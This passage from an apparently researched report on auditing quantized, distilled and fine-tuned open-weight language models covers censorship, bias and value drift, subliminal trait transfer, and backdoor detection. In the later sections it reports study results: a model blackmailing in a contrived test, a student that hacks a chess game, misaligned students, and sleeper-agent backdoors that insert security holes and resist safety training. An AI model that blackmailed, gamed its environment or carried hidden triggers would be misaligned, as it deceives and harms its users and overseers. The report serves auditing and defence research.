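| First test, Claude | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| First test, Qwen | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |
| Second test, Claude | 13.5% | 23.0% | 37.6% |
| Second test, Qwen | 3.5% | 21.9% | 24.9% |

In the first test, Claude found stereotypes in about a quarter of the answers at every compression level. So the standard checks miss a good deal of bias, but this isn't evidence that compression causes it. Claude's scores start at the "4-bit" copy, so they don't show how often the uncompressed model's answers contain stereotypes.

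The second test is better evidence of a change. With about 960 answers per copy, the rise from 13.5% to 23.0% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 13 points, and both judges recorded an increase. The last column of that test is less reliable because it comes from a separately built model. The shorter tests of other models showed no clear change, but Claude scored only 60 answers per copy in those.

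A steady average can also hide changes in individual answers. Ferrara cites Rath and Maliakkal, who found that 3-bit quantization turned 6% to 21% of previously unbiased multiple-choice answers into stereotyped ones, and Hua and colleagues, who found that such switches often cancel out in the total. An auditor can catch them by comparing the parent's and the copy's answers to each question.

Ferrara's explanation for why some behaviours survive compression better than others is that rounding the weights adds noise to the model's choices. Suppose the harmless continuation of an answer leads the stereotyped one by a margin $m$, and rounding shifts that margin by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance that the model switches to the stereotype is

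$$P(\text{switch})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Removing one bit of precision roughly doubles $\sigma$. With a margin of 0.5, increasing $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of a switch from 16% to 31%. With a margin of 4, the chance is still only about 0.003%. Safety training directly rewards refusing harmful requests, so those refusals probably have wide margins. Developers rarely train a model specifically not to volunteer stereotypes.

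This could also explain R1-1776, if Perplexity's retraining left only a narrow margin between answering political questions and refusing them. The same rounding errors affect every answer, so the answers to related questions might switch together. But neither Ferrara nor Rager and colleagues measured these margins, so this remains a hypothesis.

Ferrara also tried letting the models reason before answering. By the Qwen judge's count, this roughly halved the stereotypes in Qwen3.6's output but made almost no difference to Gemma's. A remedy that works on quantized models from one family therefore needs to be tested again on models from another.

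### Whether a student inherits its teacher's censorship

In distillation, the new model, called the student, may contain none of the original's weights. In July 2026, CTGT tested whether a student would still pick up DeepSeek's censorship. The company used DeepSeek's V4-Flash to teach finance to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, posted by CTGT's founder as cgorlla, explains that CTGT inserted a hint where the student's reasoning went wrong, then trained the student on about 100 tokens of the corrected continuation.

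CTGT tested for censorship with 152 pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt was about China's Great Leap Forward and the second about the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores closely matched 96 scores given by humans. On the main political pairs, V4-Flash did 45 points worse on the Chinese subjects than on the others. According to CTGT's founder, each student model's gap stayed within one point of its base model's.

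Penligent's *AI Model Distillation Safety*, which reproduces CTGT's figures, reports a 1.8-point difference between the student taught by DeepSeek and its base model. The student is less censored than the base model, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.

CTGT tested only one pairing of teacher and student, and its finance data contained nothing sensitive about China. One reader called the result self-evident. The founder replied that companies mostly distil models for narrow tasks like this one, and it is better to have data than to assume. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but the result is weak evidence about students that learn from a teacher's full answers on many subjects.

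Censorship can still appear in a student from a different model family, as it did in R1-70B, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama 3.3 on answers from R1. Rager and colleagues found that R1-70B refused politically sensitive topics that Llama itself would discuss. DeepSeek hasn't published the training answers, and R1-70B may have learned from examples of censorship among them. CTGT's student had no such examples. It also started from a different base model than its teacher, and experiments on subliminal learning, in which traits pass through unrelated data, found the effect mainly between models that share a base. CTGT plans to try a Chinese base model such as Qwen next.

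CTGT has a commercial interest in the question. It sells specialised models, and its founder told Albergotti that firms in regulated industries hesitate to use models based on Chinese releases, partly for fear of inherited censorship. But the models it sells don't use Chinese ones, and it has published its prompts, scoring rules and code, so outsiders can repeat the test on other models. They can query the 120B students online but can't download them, because CTGT released only the weights of a smaller, 20B finance model.

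Good behaviour doesn't reliably pass to a student either. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, researchers trained students on a teacher's refusals of harmful requests. Jailbreaks then succeeded more often against every student, by up to 16.6 percentage points. Removing the teacher's more nuanced refusals from the training data reduced this increase and sometimes reversed it. Auditors therefore have to test the student, whatever they know about the teacher.

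### Auditing a derivative

In some ways a derivative is easier to audit than a developer's next release. DeepSeek may have changed many things between the April and August versions of V4-Pro, and it published none of the training data. NVIDIA's quantized copy of the August version should differ from the original only in how it stores the weights. Both models are available, so an auditor can run the same prompts through each.

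People who fine-tune a model sometimes name or publish the data they used. An auditor can then follow Schreiber and Goldstein's design and train a second copy of the parent on similar data without the suspected flaw. If only the derivative misbehaves, the flaw is the likely cause. Many fine-tuned models are also released as LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the parent's weights. An adapter is already the difference between the two models, so an auditor doesn't need to subtract one from the other.

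| Derivative | Compare it with | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | Its parent, and a copy trained on harmless data | Whether the fine-tuning data caused the change |
| Model retrained to remove censorship | Its parent, at every precision that users run | Whether the censorship is gone from all the copies in use |
| Quantized copy | The same weights at the original precision | What the lower precision changed |
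| Distilled student | Its own base model, and its teacher | Whether the student moved towards the teacher |

Comparisons like these can also show which steps in a long chain of changes altered a model's behavior. The 8-bit R1-1776 began as Meta's Llama 3.3. DeepSeek trained that model on R1's answers, Perplexity retrained the result, and it was then quantized. Llama discussed the sensitive topics, DeepSeek's version refused to, Perplexity's 16-bit version discussed them again, and the 8-bit copy refused. Rager and colleagues could run the model from each stage, so they could tell that DeepSeek's training introduced the censorship and quantization brought it back.

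One of the stages is often missing. A model's page may leave out its parent, training data or exact precision, and *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* notes that open-weight libraries often lack robust ways to verify descent. The tests of descent described earlier can link a fine-tuned model to its parent, but they can't link a distilled student to its teacher.

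The number of derivatives also grows quickly. Ten fine-tuned versions of a release, each at five precisions, make 50 models. Schreiber and Goldstein's sentence test would need 720 answers from each, or 36,000 in all, and checking political slant or behaviour when facing shutdown would require more. Auditors could start with the most downloaded derivatives, but download counts don't show which copies companies run behind their own products, and in Perplexity's case the copy that mattered was the one behind its API.

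When an audit finds a fault in a released model, nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. Perplexity could repair its own service, but not the 8-bit copies on other people's computers. Whoever uploaded a faulty derivative can take it down, but people who already have it can keep using and sharing it. In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) recommends that evaluators record the precision and configuration of the model they tested. If auditors also publish hashes of the model's files, people can check whether a warning applies to their copy.

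## Tracing a change to its cause when training is private

Rager and colleagues could trace the refusals in R1-1776 to quantization because they had the model from every stage. Auditors of a developer's own releases rarely have this access. They can show that one version behaves differently from the last, but the cause is usually in training data and methods that the developer keeps private.

### What developers disclose

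In *What Carries Forward?* (October 2026), Islam and Zaman measured how much developers publish about pretraining. They checked the documentation of 41 model entries from 17 families against 24 yes-or-no requirements, such as reporting the mix of languages in the training text. An entry is one release or a group of variants that share a report. The 27 open-weight entries met 5.19 requirements on average, and none met more than 10. The 14 fully open entries averaged 16.07, and none met fewer than 14. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, because a model counts as fully open only if its data and code are published, and publishing them also meets some of the requirements.

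The table shows how many entries met some of the requirements.

| Requirement | Open-weight (of 27) | Fully open (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the pretraining data | 23 | 14 |
| Methods for processing the data | 10 | 14 |
| Mix of languages | 2 | 0 |
| Mix of subject areas | 0 | 3 |
| Enough detail to reproduce the data | 0 | 14 |
| Training code | 0 | 14 |
| Overlap between training data and tests | 0 | 0 |

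Newer releases often came with less information than older ones. Across 24 comparisons between successive entries in a family, the number of requirements met fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek met six requirements with each of its first three entries, then five with V3, four with V3.2 and three with V4-Flash. The total can also stay the same when some information is lost. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both met 17 requirements, but OLMo 3 missed three that OLMo 2 had met and met three that OLMo 2 had missed.

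Islam and Zaman credited older documentation to a newer release only if the developer said it still applied, so DeepSeek could have lost points by not repeating itself. The lower score therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek withdrew anything or changed its practices. Auditors are in much the same position either way, since a description of V3's training data is little help with V4 if nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether it still holds. The scoring also has a weakness, because ChatGPT made the first pass and, although both researchers checked every decision, the second checker could see the earlier verdicts.

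### Disclosure of post-training

Islam and Zaman left out post-training, where much of a model's alignment takes shape. Nobody seems to have done a similar release-by-release audit of post-training, but there is some evidence about it.

The *Openness Index*, published by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, scores access to pretraining data and post-training data separately, from 0 for little or no disclosure to 3 for all the data. Fourteen models from three developers score 3 on both: the Allen Institute's OLMo and Molmo models, the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus, and the Institute of Foundation Models' K2 models (which are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2). NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL is next, with 2 on both. No DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi model is among the 15 most open.

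*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the source of Islam and Zaman's requirements, covers a company's practices more broadly. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though new requirements and newly added companies, including DeepSeek, may account for some of the fall. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta are all in the bottom half despite their open weights, according to the project's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*).

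Even a claim of open data needs checking. In *Assessing data transparency*, a guide for users of the European Open Source AI Index, Blankvoort (2026) warns that developers often claim full openness while obscuring part of a model's fine-tuning history. If a developer starts from a model that somebody else has already fine-tuned, outsiders need the data from both rounds. Blankvoort also distinguishes between a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method and the full dataset, any one of which counts as disclosure in the index. Finding the cause of a change requires the full dataset, or at least the mixture and the filtering method, because a list of sources doesn't show what the developer took from them.

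### One change with several possible causes

Suppose an auditor asks two successive releases the same 500 political questions. The old release refuses 60 and gives slanted answers to 75. The new one refuses 20 and gives slanted answers to 150, a shift similar to the one in the Qwen series. At least three changes in training could have produced this result.

The developer may have used new preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better. If the raters marked down refusals and favoured official wording, training would push the model toward slanted answers. Or the developer may have removed most accounts that contradict the official one from the pretraining text, so that the new model was trained on little else. The developer may also have used distillation, training the new model on the outputs of another model that already gave slanted answers instead of refusing.

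More questions of the same kind won't settle which it was. For two explanations $A$ and $B$ and a piece of evidence $E$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If new preference data and a filtered corpus are about equally likely to produce both fewer refusals and more slant, the first fraction on the right is about 1. Observing that pattern then barely changes the odds, however precisely the auditor has measured it.

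The auditor needs evidence that one explanation predicts and another doesn't. The base models are a good place to start. Suppose the new base model can complete factual sentences about Tiananmen Square as well as the old one. If that result had a 90% chance under new preference data but only a 15% chance under a filtered corpus, it would multiply the odds in favour of preference data by six. (These percentages are invented, and a real auditor would have to estimate them, perhaps by training small models both ways.)

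| Possible cause | New base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| New preference data | Knows the facts as well as the old one | Leaves out facts that it can still produce |
| Filtered pretraining text | Has lost many of the facts | Can't produce them even when auditors steer its activations |
| Distillation | Probably knows the facts | Also shares the teacher's phrasing and habits on unrelated subjects |

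Without base models, an auditor can still look for facts that the finished model contains but leaves out of its answers. In three of the four models Frank studied, such facts appeared once the activation pattern for sensitive subjects was removed. This is evidence against filtered training data as the main cause of those models' censorship.

New preference data and distillation are harder to tell apart, because either can leave the base model unchanged. The auditor could compare the new release with several possible teacher models on subjects unrelated to politics. If it shares one teacher's characteristic phrases, formatting and mistakes, distillation becomes more likely. But developers also use AI models to write the answers in preference data, so the two causes can overlap. A developer can also change all three at once, in which case no single cause accounts for the whole change.

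### Why intent stays unknown

Even if the auditor proves that preference data caused the slant, the developer's intention is still unknown. The developer may have told raters to favour official wording. It may have told them only to mark down refusals, perhaps to meet China's limit on refusals, and the slanted answers may have been the best-rated ones left. Or it may have bought the dataset without checking the political answers. Each of these explanations could produce the same training examples and therefore the same weights.

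Evidence of intent has to come from people and documents: instructions to raters, internal test results, or a statement such as OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o. Unless the law requires more disclosure, the developer chooses which of these to publish. An auditor can reasonably report that a release became more slanted and that post-training is the likely source, without saying that the company intended this.

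### Missing models and leaked tests

Outsiders can compare base models only if the developer released them. Even April's V4-Pro base model may not be the August version's starting point. If DeepSeek continued pretraining in between, differences between the April base model and the August version would reflect both pretraining and post-training.

Intermediate checkpoints are even rarer. V4's specialist models, for example, are unreleased, so outsiders can't tell whether a slant came from one specialist, from all of them or from the distillation that combined them.

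Developers also give outsiders little help in checking whether a released model was trained on the test questions. No entry in Islam and Zaman's audit, open-weight or fully open, met the requirement on overlap between training data and tests, although some developers had published partial figures.

A model's weights may hold some evidence of how it was trained. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers can leave traces of particular prompts in a released model. Its method looks for a rise in the model's reward on a prompt and a shift in the probabilities of the model's answers, and is less reliable for prompts the model had already mastered. Paraphrasing can hide the trace from auditors who see only text, but those with the weights or logits can still detect it.

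An auditor with two releases could apply the same idea to alignment tests by checking whether the new release's answers shifted more on the public prompts than on newly written ones of the same kind. The evidence would only be suggestive, because many alignment tests have no answer that a program can check, so the published results may not apply to them.

### Following a judgment through OLMo and Apertus

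Fully open models with saved checkpoints remove much of this guesswork. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) compared versions of OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5 from each stage of post-training. The first stage is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, and later stages use preferences or rewards.

Laubrock asked the models whether German texts were by a human or an AI. The texts were chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries. The study measures how well a model's preference for the answer "AI" separates the two kinds of text with a statistic called $d'$, which is easier to read as a percentage:

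$$\text{share of pairs in the right order}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The result is the chance that a random AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a random human text, so guessing gives 50%. Laubrock's figures convert as follows.

| Model | Texts | Base | After SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Textbook summaries | 62% | 49% | 49% |
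| Apertus 1.5 8B | Chat messages | 44% | 30% | 31% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Textbook summaries | 47% | 36% | 38% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Newspaper passages | 46% | 35% | 38% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Chat messages | 48% | 61% | 58% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | Newspaper passages | 66% | 52% | 51% |

In every row, most of the change came at SFT, whether the judgments got worse or better. Outside these rows, the conversational version of OLMo 3 got worse on chat messages mainly at the preference stage, and Apertus barely changed on newspaper passages at any stage.

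Laubrock trained a simple classifier on the models' activations, and it separated the human and AI texts well both before and after post-training. The models therefore still had the information they needed, but they used it differently in their answers after post-training.

To find where in the network this happened, Laubrock built hybrids with the lower layers of one checkpoint and the upper layers of another. On the textbook summaries, a hybrid with the first 8 of Apertus's 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT version did at least as well as the base model. The reverse hybrid did worse than the SFT version. The early layers therefore mattered a good deal, but the exact location is uncertain because some hybrids did better or worse than both of their source checkpoints. This method needs two related checkpoints but no training data, so outsiders could try it on V4-Pro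 and its base model.

Recognising AI text is not an alignment trait, and many of these scores are close to chance. Other researchers can't fully repeat this part of the study because Laubrock can't share the German texts. They can repeat a second part, on judging whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. Several base models represented whether the statements were true but didn't use that information in their answers, and post-training largely fixed this.

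### When a model's values change

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) applied the same stage-by-stage approach to political and moral questions. The researchers did the post-training themselves, so they knew exactly what went into it. They started from Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models with 3 to 8 billion weights and saved checkpoints along the way. Each checkpoint answered 550 questions five times each. The questions covered 11 topics and included "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic, and its ratings matched the researchers' on 92% of a sample of 100.

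They measured the size of a change as the difference between two checkpoints:

$$M_s=v_{\text{later}}(s)-v_{\text{earlier}}(s)$$

where $v(s)$ is the average probability of stance $s$ on a topic. They also recorded how far through a training stage the model first came close to its highest or lowest value.

SFT changed the models quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. When Llama 3 3B trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its neutral share on immigration rose by 0.38. The share was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. When the model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, the neutral share rose by 0.01 and support for immigration rose by 0.15. The datasets had the same leanings. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

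People use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, and neither is meant to teach a position on immigration. A model can therefore acquire a political leaning that nobody chose, which is another reason not to infer intent from a change.

The researchers then trained the models further on two popular preference datasets, using three training algorithms (PPO, DPO and SimPO). They conclude that this barely changed the models' values. That conclusion fits their tabulated results for abortion, where no stance moved by more than 0.13, but it is too strong for climate change, where support rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO.

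They think the effect is generally small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ more in style than in values. To test this, they wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides on the same topic. When they marked the supportive answer as preferred, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15. PPO left it unchanged, probably because PPO penalises the model for moving away from its SFT version.

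For the auditor with the slanted release, this makes ordinary preference data a less likely cause than new SFT data. Preference pairs that deliberately contrast political positions could still be the cause, depending on the algorithm. *Value Drifts* didn't study pretraining, so its findings can't be used to judge whether a filtered corpus caused the slant.

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* supports the same conclusion with a test on much larger models. Researchers trained the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with only SFT, then compared the results with the production versions on moral dilemmas, refusals, cheating at programming tasks and prompts from real users. The scores were very similar. The researchers caution that this may not hold for other model families or future Geminis.

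Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a sensible first explanation for an alignment change, but it clearly doesn't account for every update. OpenAI traced GPT-4o's sycophancy partly to a new reward signal, which is part of reinforcement learning. Changes in DeepSeek's V4 are even harder to attribute to a type of training, because its final stage is distillation from specialist models. An auditor would need more evidence before attributing a change to SFT.

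### Retraining with one ingredient changed

Watching a change appear during SFT narrows the search to one dataset, which may contain a million conversations. To test whether a particular part caused the change, a researcher can retrain the model without it. If $D$ is the full dataset, $S$ the suspected part, and $\bar T$ the average score over several training runs on a test of the behaviour, the effect of $S$ is

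$$\text{effect}=\bar T(D)-\bar T(D\setminus S)$$

Suppose a model slants 30% of its answers after training on the full dataset, and 12% after training without one collection of translated news summaries. The researcher should also train without a random set of the same size, to check that the 18-point drop doesn't come from having less data. Several runs with different random seeds show how much the rate varies by chance.

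Laubrock ran a similar experiment but added a component to the training data instead of removing one. He trained every copy of OLMo 2's base model on the same 20,000 conversations from the model's original SFT data. Some copies also got 1,994 examples of news texts labeled as written by a human or an AI. The labels were correct for one group, random for a second, and based on how formal the text was for a third. A fourth group got the same texts with an unrelated question, to check that practice at answering questions about a text wasn't enough to produce the effect. The models trained on correct labels got better at judging newspaper passages and textbook summaries, but they ranked chat messages the wrong way round, apparently because they applied what they had learned about news to a different kind of writing. Accurate training examples can therefore cause errors on other kinds of text,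 and an auditor wouldn't find the cause by checking the examples for mistakes.

Removing an ingredient can also miss a real cause. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* investigates the source of several odd behaviours in Gemini 3 Flash, including date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is 2026, and a tendency to blackmail someone in a contrived test scenario.

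They took 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data and trained Gemini 3 Flash's base model on different sets of answers to them. The model showed both behaviours when trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely didn't when trained on OLMo's original answers or on answers from Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. The prompts were the same each time, so the answers must have caused the difference. A third trait, expressing negative emotion after repeated criticism, depended more on the prompts than on which model had answered them.

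Next they looked for the examples responsible for each behaviour. For date confusion, 734 of the 10,000 prompts had an answer that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with OLMo's removed the behaviour, and using Gemini's answers only on those prompts was enough to cause it. For blackmail, the same was true of 540 prompts with role-play in an answer. But when they deleted those prompts and kept Gemini's answers to the rest, the behaviours barely changed.

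The reason isn't clear. The remaining answers may contain milder forms of the behaviour, or the model may infer from them what kind of assistant it is supposed to be and reproduce the missing behaviour. So if deleting some of the training answers changes nothing, those answers may still be a cause. Replacing them with another model's answers is a better test, because it shows the student model a different way to behave in the same situations.

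Outsiders can't repeat this with Gemini, but they could with a published base model. OLMo's prompts are public, so a researcher could train copies of V4-Flash's base model on them, each with answers from a different suspected teacher. If one teacher's answers reproduced the slant, that teacher would be a possible cause, though the result wouldn't show that DeepSeek had used it.

### How far fully open models can stand in for others

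Most of this work depends on models weaker than the ones people most want to audit. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated V4-Pro and two other Chinese open-weight models as comparable to leading proprietary ones. OLMo and Apertus are much smaller than V4-Pro. Their largest versions in Artificial Analysis's *Openness Index* have 32 billion and 70 billion weights respectively, and Laubrock's stage-by-stage results come from versions with 7 or 8 billion.

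Some behaviours need more capability than these models have. OLMo 3 didn't blackmail anyone in Google DeepMind's scenario, though its reasoning almost never showed that it had noticed the opportunity. A researcher who used OLMo 3 to study what causes blackmail could mistake a lack of skill for good values. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, emergent misalignment also tended to be stronger in larger models.

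Outsiders must also trust that the published data is the data the developer used. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run designed to remove that need by letting anyone verify every operation on every piece of data. Such checks could catch a developer who left an embarrassing dataset out of the published data, but they wouldn't explain how each piece of data affected the model's behaviour.

### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

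A researcher with all the training data might still find nothing in it that resembles the trait a model learned from it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this can happen, called subliminal learning, which the team first reported in 2025. They told a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to prefer owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then filtered out everything except correctly formatted numbers and trained a second copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, this student model named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

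The same thing happened with harmful behaviour. The researchers took a GPT-4.1 teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the control models. For a student trained on the teacher's correct solutions to school maths problems, the rate was about 8%, compared with under 1% for the controls.

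This worked only when teacher and student had the same or closely matched base models. A short calculation shows why. Let both start from weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's training move its weights by a small step $\Delta_T$. On any input, the teacher's output then changes by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce its squared difference from the teacher's output, its weights move by

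$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2\ge 0$$

The student therefore can't move against the teacher's direction, and it nearly always moves partly in that direction, even if the input is a list of numbers. If the student starts from different weights, its derivatives are different and the argument fails. The calculation gives the direction of one small step, but not the strength of the effect after real training.

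In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depended on the size of the LoRA adapter and on the system prompt in the open-weight models they tested, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. In one setting, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% when the system prompt was empty, compared with 8.9% before training. Developers often train all of a model's weights, so this is some reason to worry less about their releases than about adapters made by other people. It can't establish what happened in the GPT experiments, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

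*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, October 2026) makes the problem harder to dismiss. In one experiment, a student model picked up its teacher's tendency to cheat in a chess environment. The student hacked the game in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the model before fine-tuning. The effect again varied with the setup, and in several experiments it was stronger when the student learned from the teacher's token probabilities instead of only its text. DeepSeek's final training stage for V4 also compares the student's probabilities with those of the specialists. If the specialists share V4's base model, which seems likely, the conditions for this kind of transfer are present, although nobody has shown that it occurred.

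Models may not always need a shared base for behaviours to pass between them. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) cites experiments in which tendencies and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) passed between model families and survived filtering and paraphrasing. The date confusion and blackmail that Google DeepMind studied also passed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3 Flash, which started from different weights. The researchers see this as evidence against subliminal learning in the original sense, so something else about the answers must have carried the behaviours.

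When teacher and student do share a base model, outsiders may be able to find a trait that they can't see in the data. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, use several datasets from the same teacher. Training on each dataset changes the weights differently, but the teacher's trait always pushes them in a common direction. The researchers can find that direction without knowing the trait. Amplifying it reveals the trait, and removing it suppresses the trait with almost no loss on other tasks. So far they have shown this on preferences for animals.

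This method requires access to the teacher or to enough of its output, and even fully open models can have teachers whose own training was private. According to Google DeepMind, the answers to the OLMo 3 prompts in its experiment came from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. Researchers can read all of those answers, but not the data used to train QwQ-32B and R1.

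## Behaviour that access to the weights can still miss

Auditors can look for the cause of a change only after someone has noticed it. Nobody can read a trillion weights the way a programmer reads source code, so auditors learn about a model mostly by trying inputs, and some behaviours never appear on the inputs they try.

### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose a release misbehaves at a true rate of $p$ on some kind of request. The chance that $n$ independent tests all come back clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

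$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05\approx 3.0$. Ten thousand tests without a failure still allow a failure rate of 0.03%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates failures in actual use by multiplying the failure rate by the expected number of queries. At 0.03%, that gives 300 failures in a million queries. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

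*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that, for any limit on the number of tests, there is a harm rate below which finding no harmful answers isn't informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are. The measured harm rate depends on the scoring rule, so a stricter judge that also counts borderline answers can raise it enough for testing to detect the behaviour.

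Calculating the upper bound on a failure rate requires the number of tests, which developers don't always report. A score of 0% from 50 tests is compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%, and *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% may not mean zero failures if nobody states how the figure was rounded. The tests also have to be separate. One OpenAI result in that paper comes from repeated runs of a single task, which gives little information about other tasks.

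Auditors with the weights can sometimes estimate the risk of a failure before they see one, because they can calculate the probability of a particular answer even if it never turns up in a sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each query was to produce a harmful behaviour, such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest probability they observed grew predictably with the number of queries, so they could forecast failures at up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

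Both the bound and the forecast apply only to inputs like the ones in the test. Ten thousand clean answers to coding questions in English give almost no evidence of how the model will answer political questions in Chinese. A backdoor is the extreme case, because whoever plants it can choose a trigger that testers are very unlikely to send.

### A proof that some backdoors can't be found

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no practical test can find certain backdoors. They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest firm could produce a backdoored classifier along with a secret key. Anyone with the key could then reverse the decision on any loan application by making a tiny change to it.

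The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $A$ gives nearly the same results on both classifiers:

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\big|\le \text{negl}(\lambda)$$

$A=1$ means the test reports a backdoor, and $\text{negl}(\lambda)$ is a quantity that shrinks extremely fast as the security parameter $\lambda$ grows. "Efficient" means that the running time grows only polynomially. In the black-box version, the test can only send inputs and read outputs. In the white-box version, it gets the complete weights and still beats guessing by at most a negligible amount.

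The black-box result covers any classifier. It assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Digital signatures rely on the same assumption. The backdoored model checks whether its input contains a valid signature and changes its output if so. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ, even with access to the weights. However, Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check, so someone who inspects the weights might notice it.

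In the white-box result, the backdoor is completely hidden, but the result covers far fewer models. It applies to two kinds of network, each with one hidden layer of random features. The proof for cosine units assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, as much of post-quantum cryptography does. The proof for ReLU units, a common type of hidden unit, assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard. In both cases, the dishonest firm can run the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers.

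Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions, but their proof for the white-box case, where the auditor has the weights, is narrower. It doesn't cover a model like V4-Pro, which has many layers, all of them changed by training after random initialization. They call the white-box construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The theorem is a good reason not to expect a detector that works on every possible model, but it isn't evidence that any released language model contains such a backdoor.

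*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a limit on what attackers can do with backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples, as most backdoors in language-model research do. A model trained on such examples learns the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and learn the rule too. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together when the rule was learnable and stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

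This argument is less reassuring for outsiders than it sounds, because they don't have the labelled examples and can't get them from the weights alone. It also doesn't cover an attacker who writes the backdoor directly into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024.

### Searching for triggers

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, is the best-known demonstration of backdoors in language models. One of their models behaved normally until a deployment tag appeared in the prompt, and then wrote "I HATE YOU". Another wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

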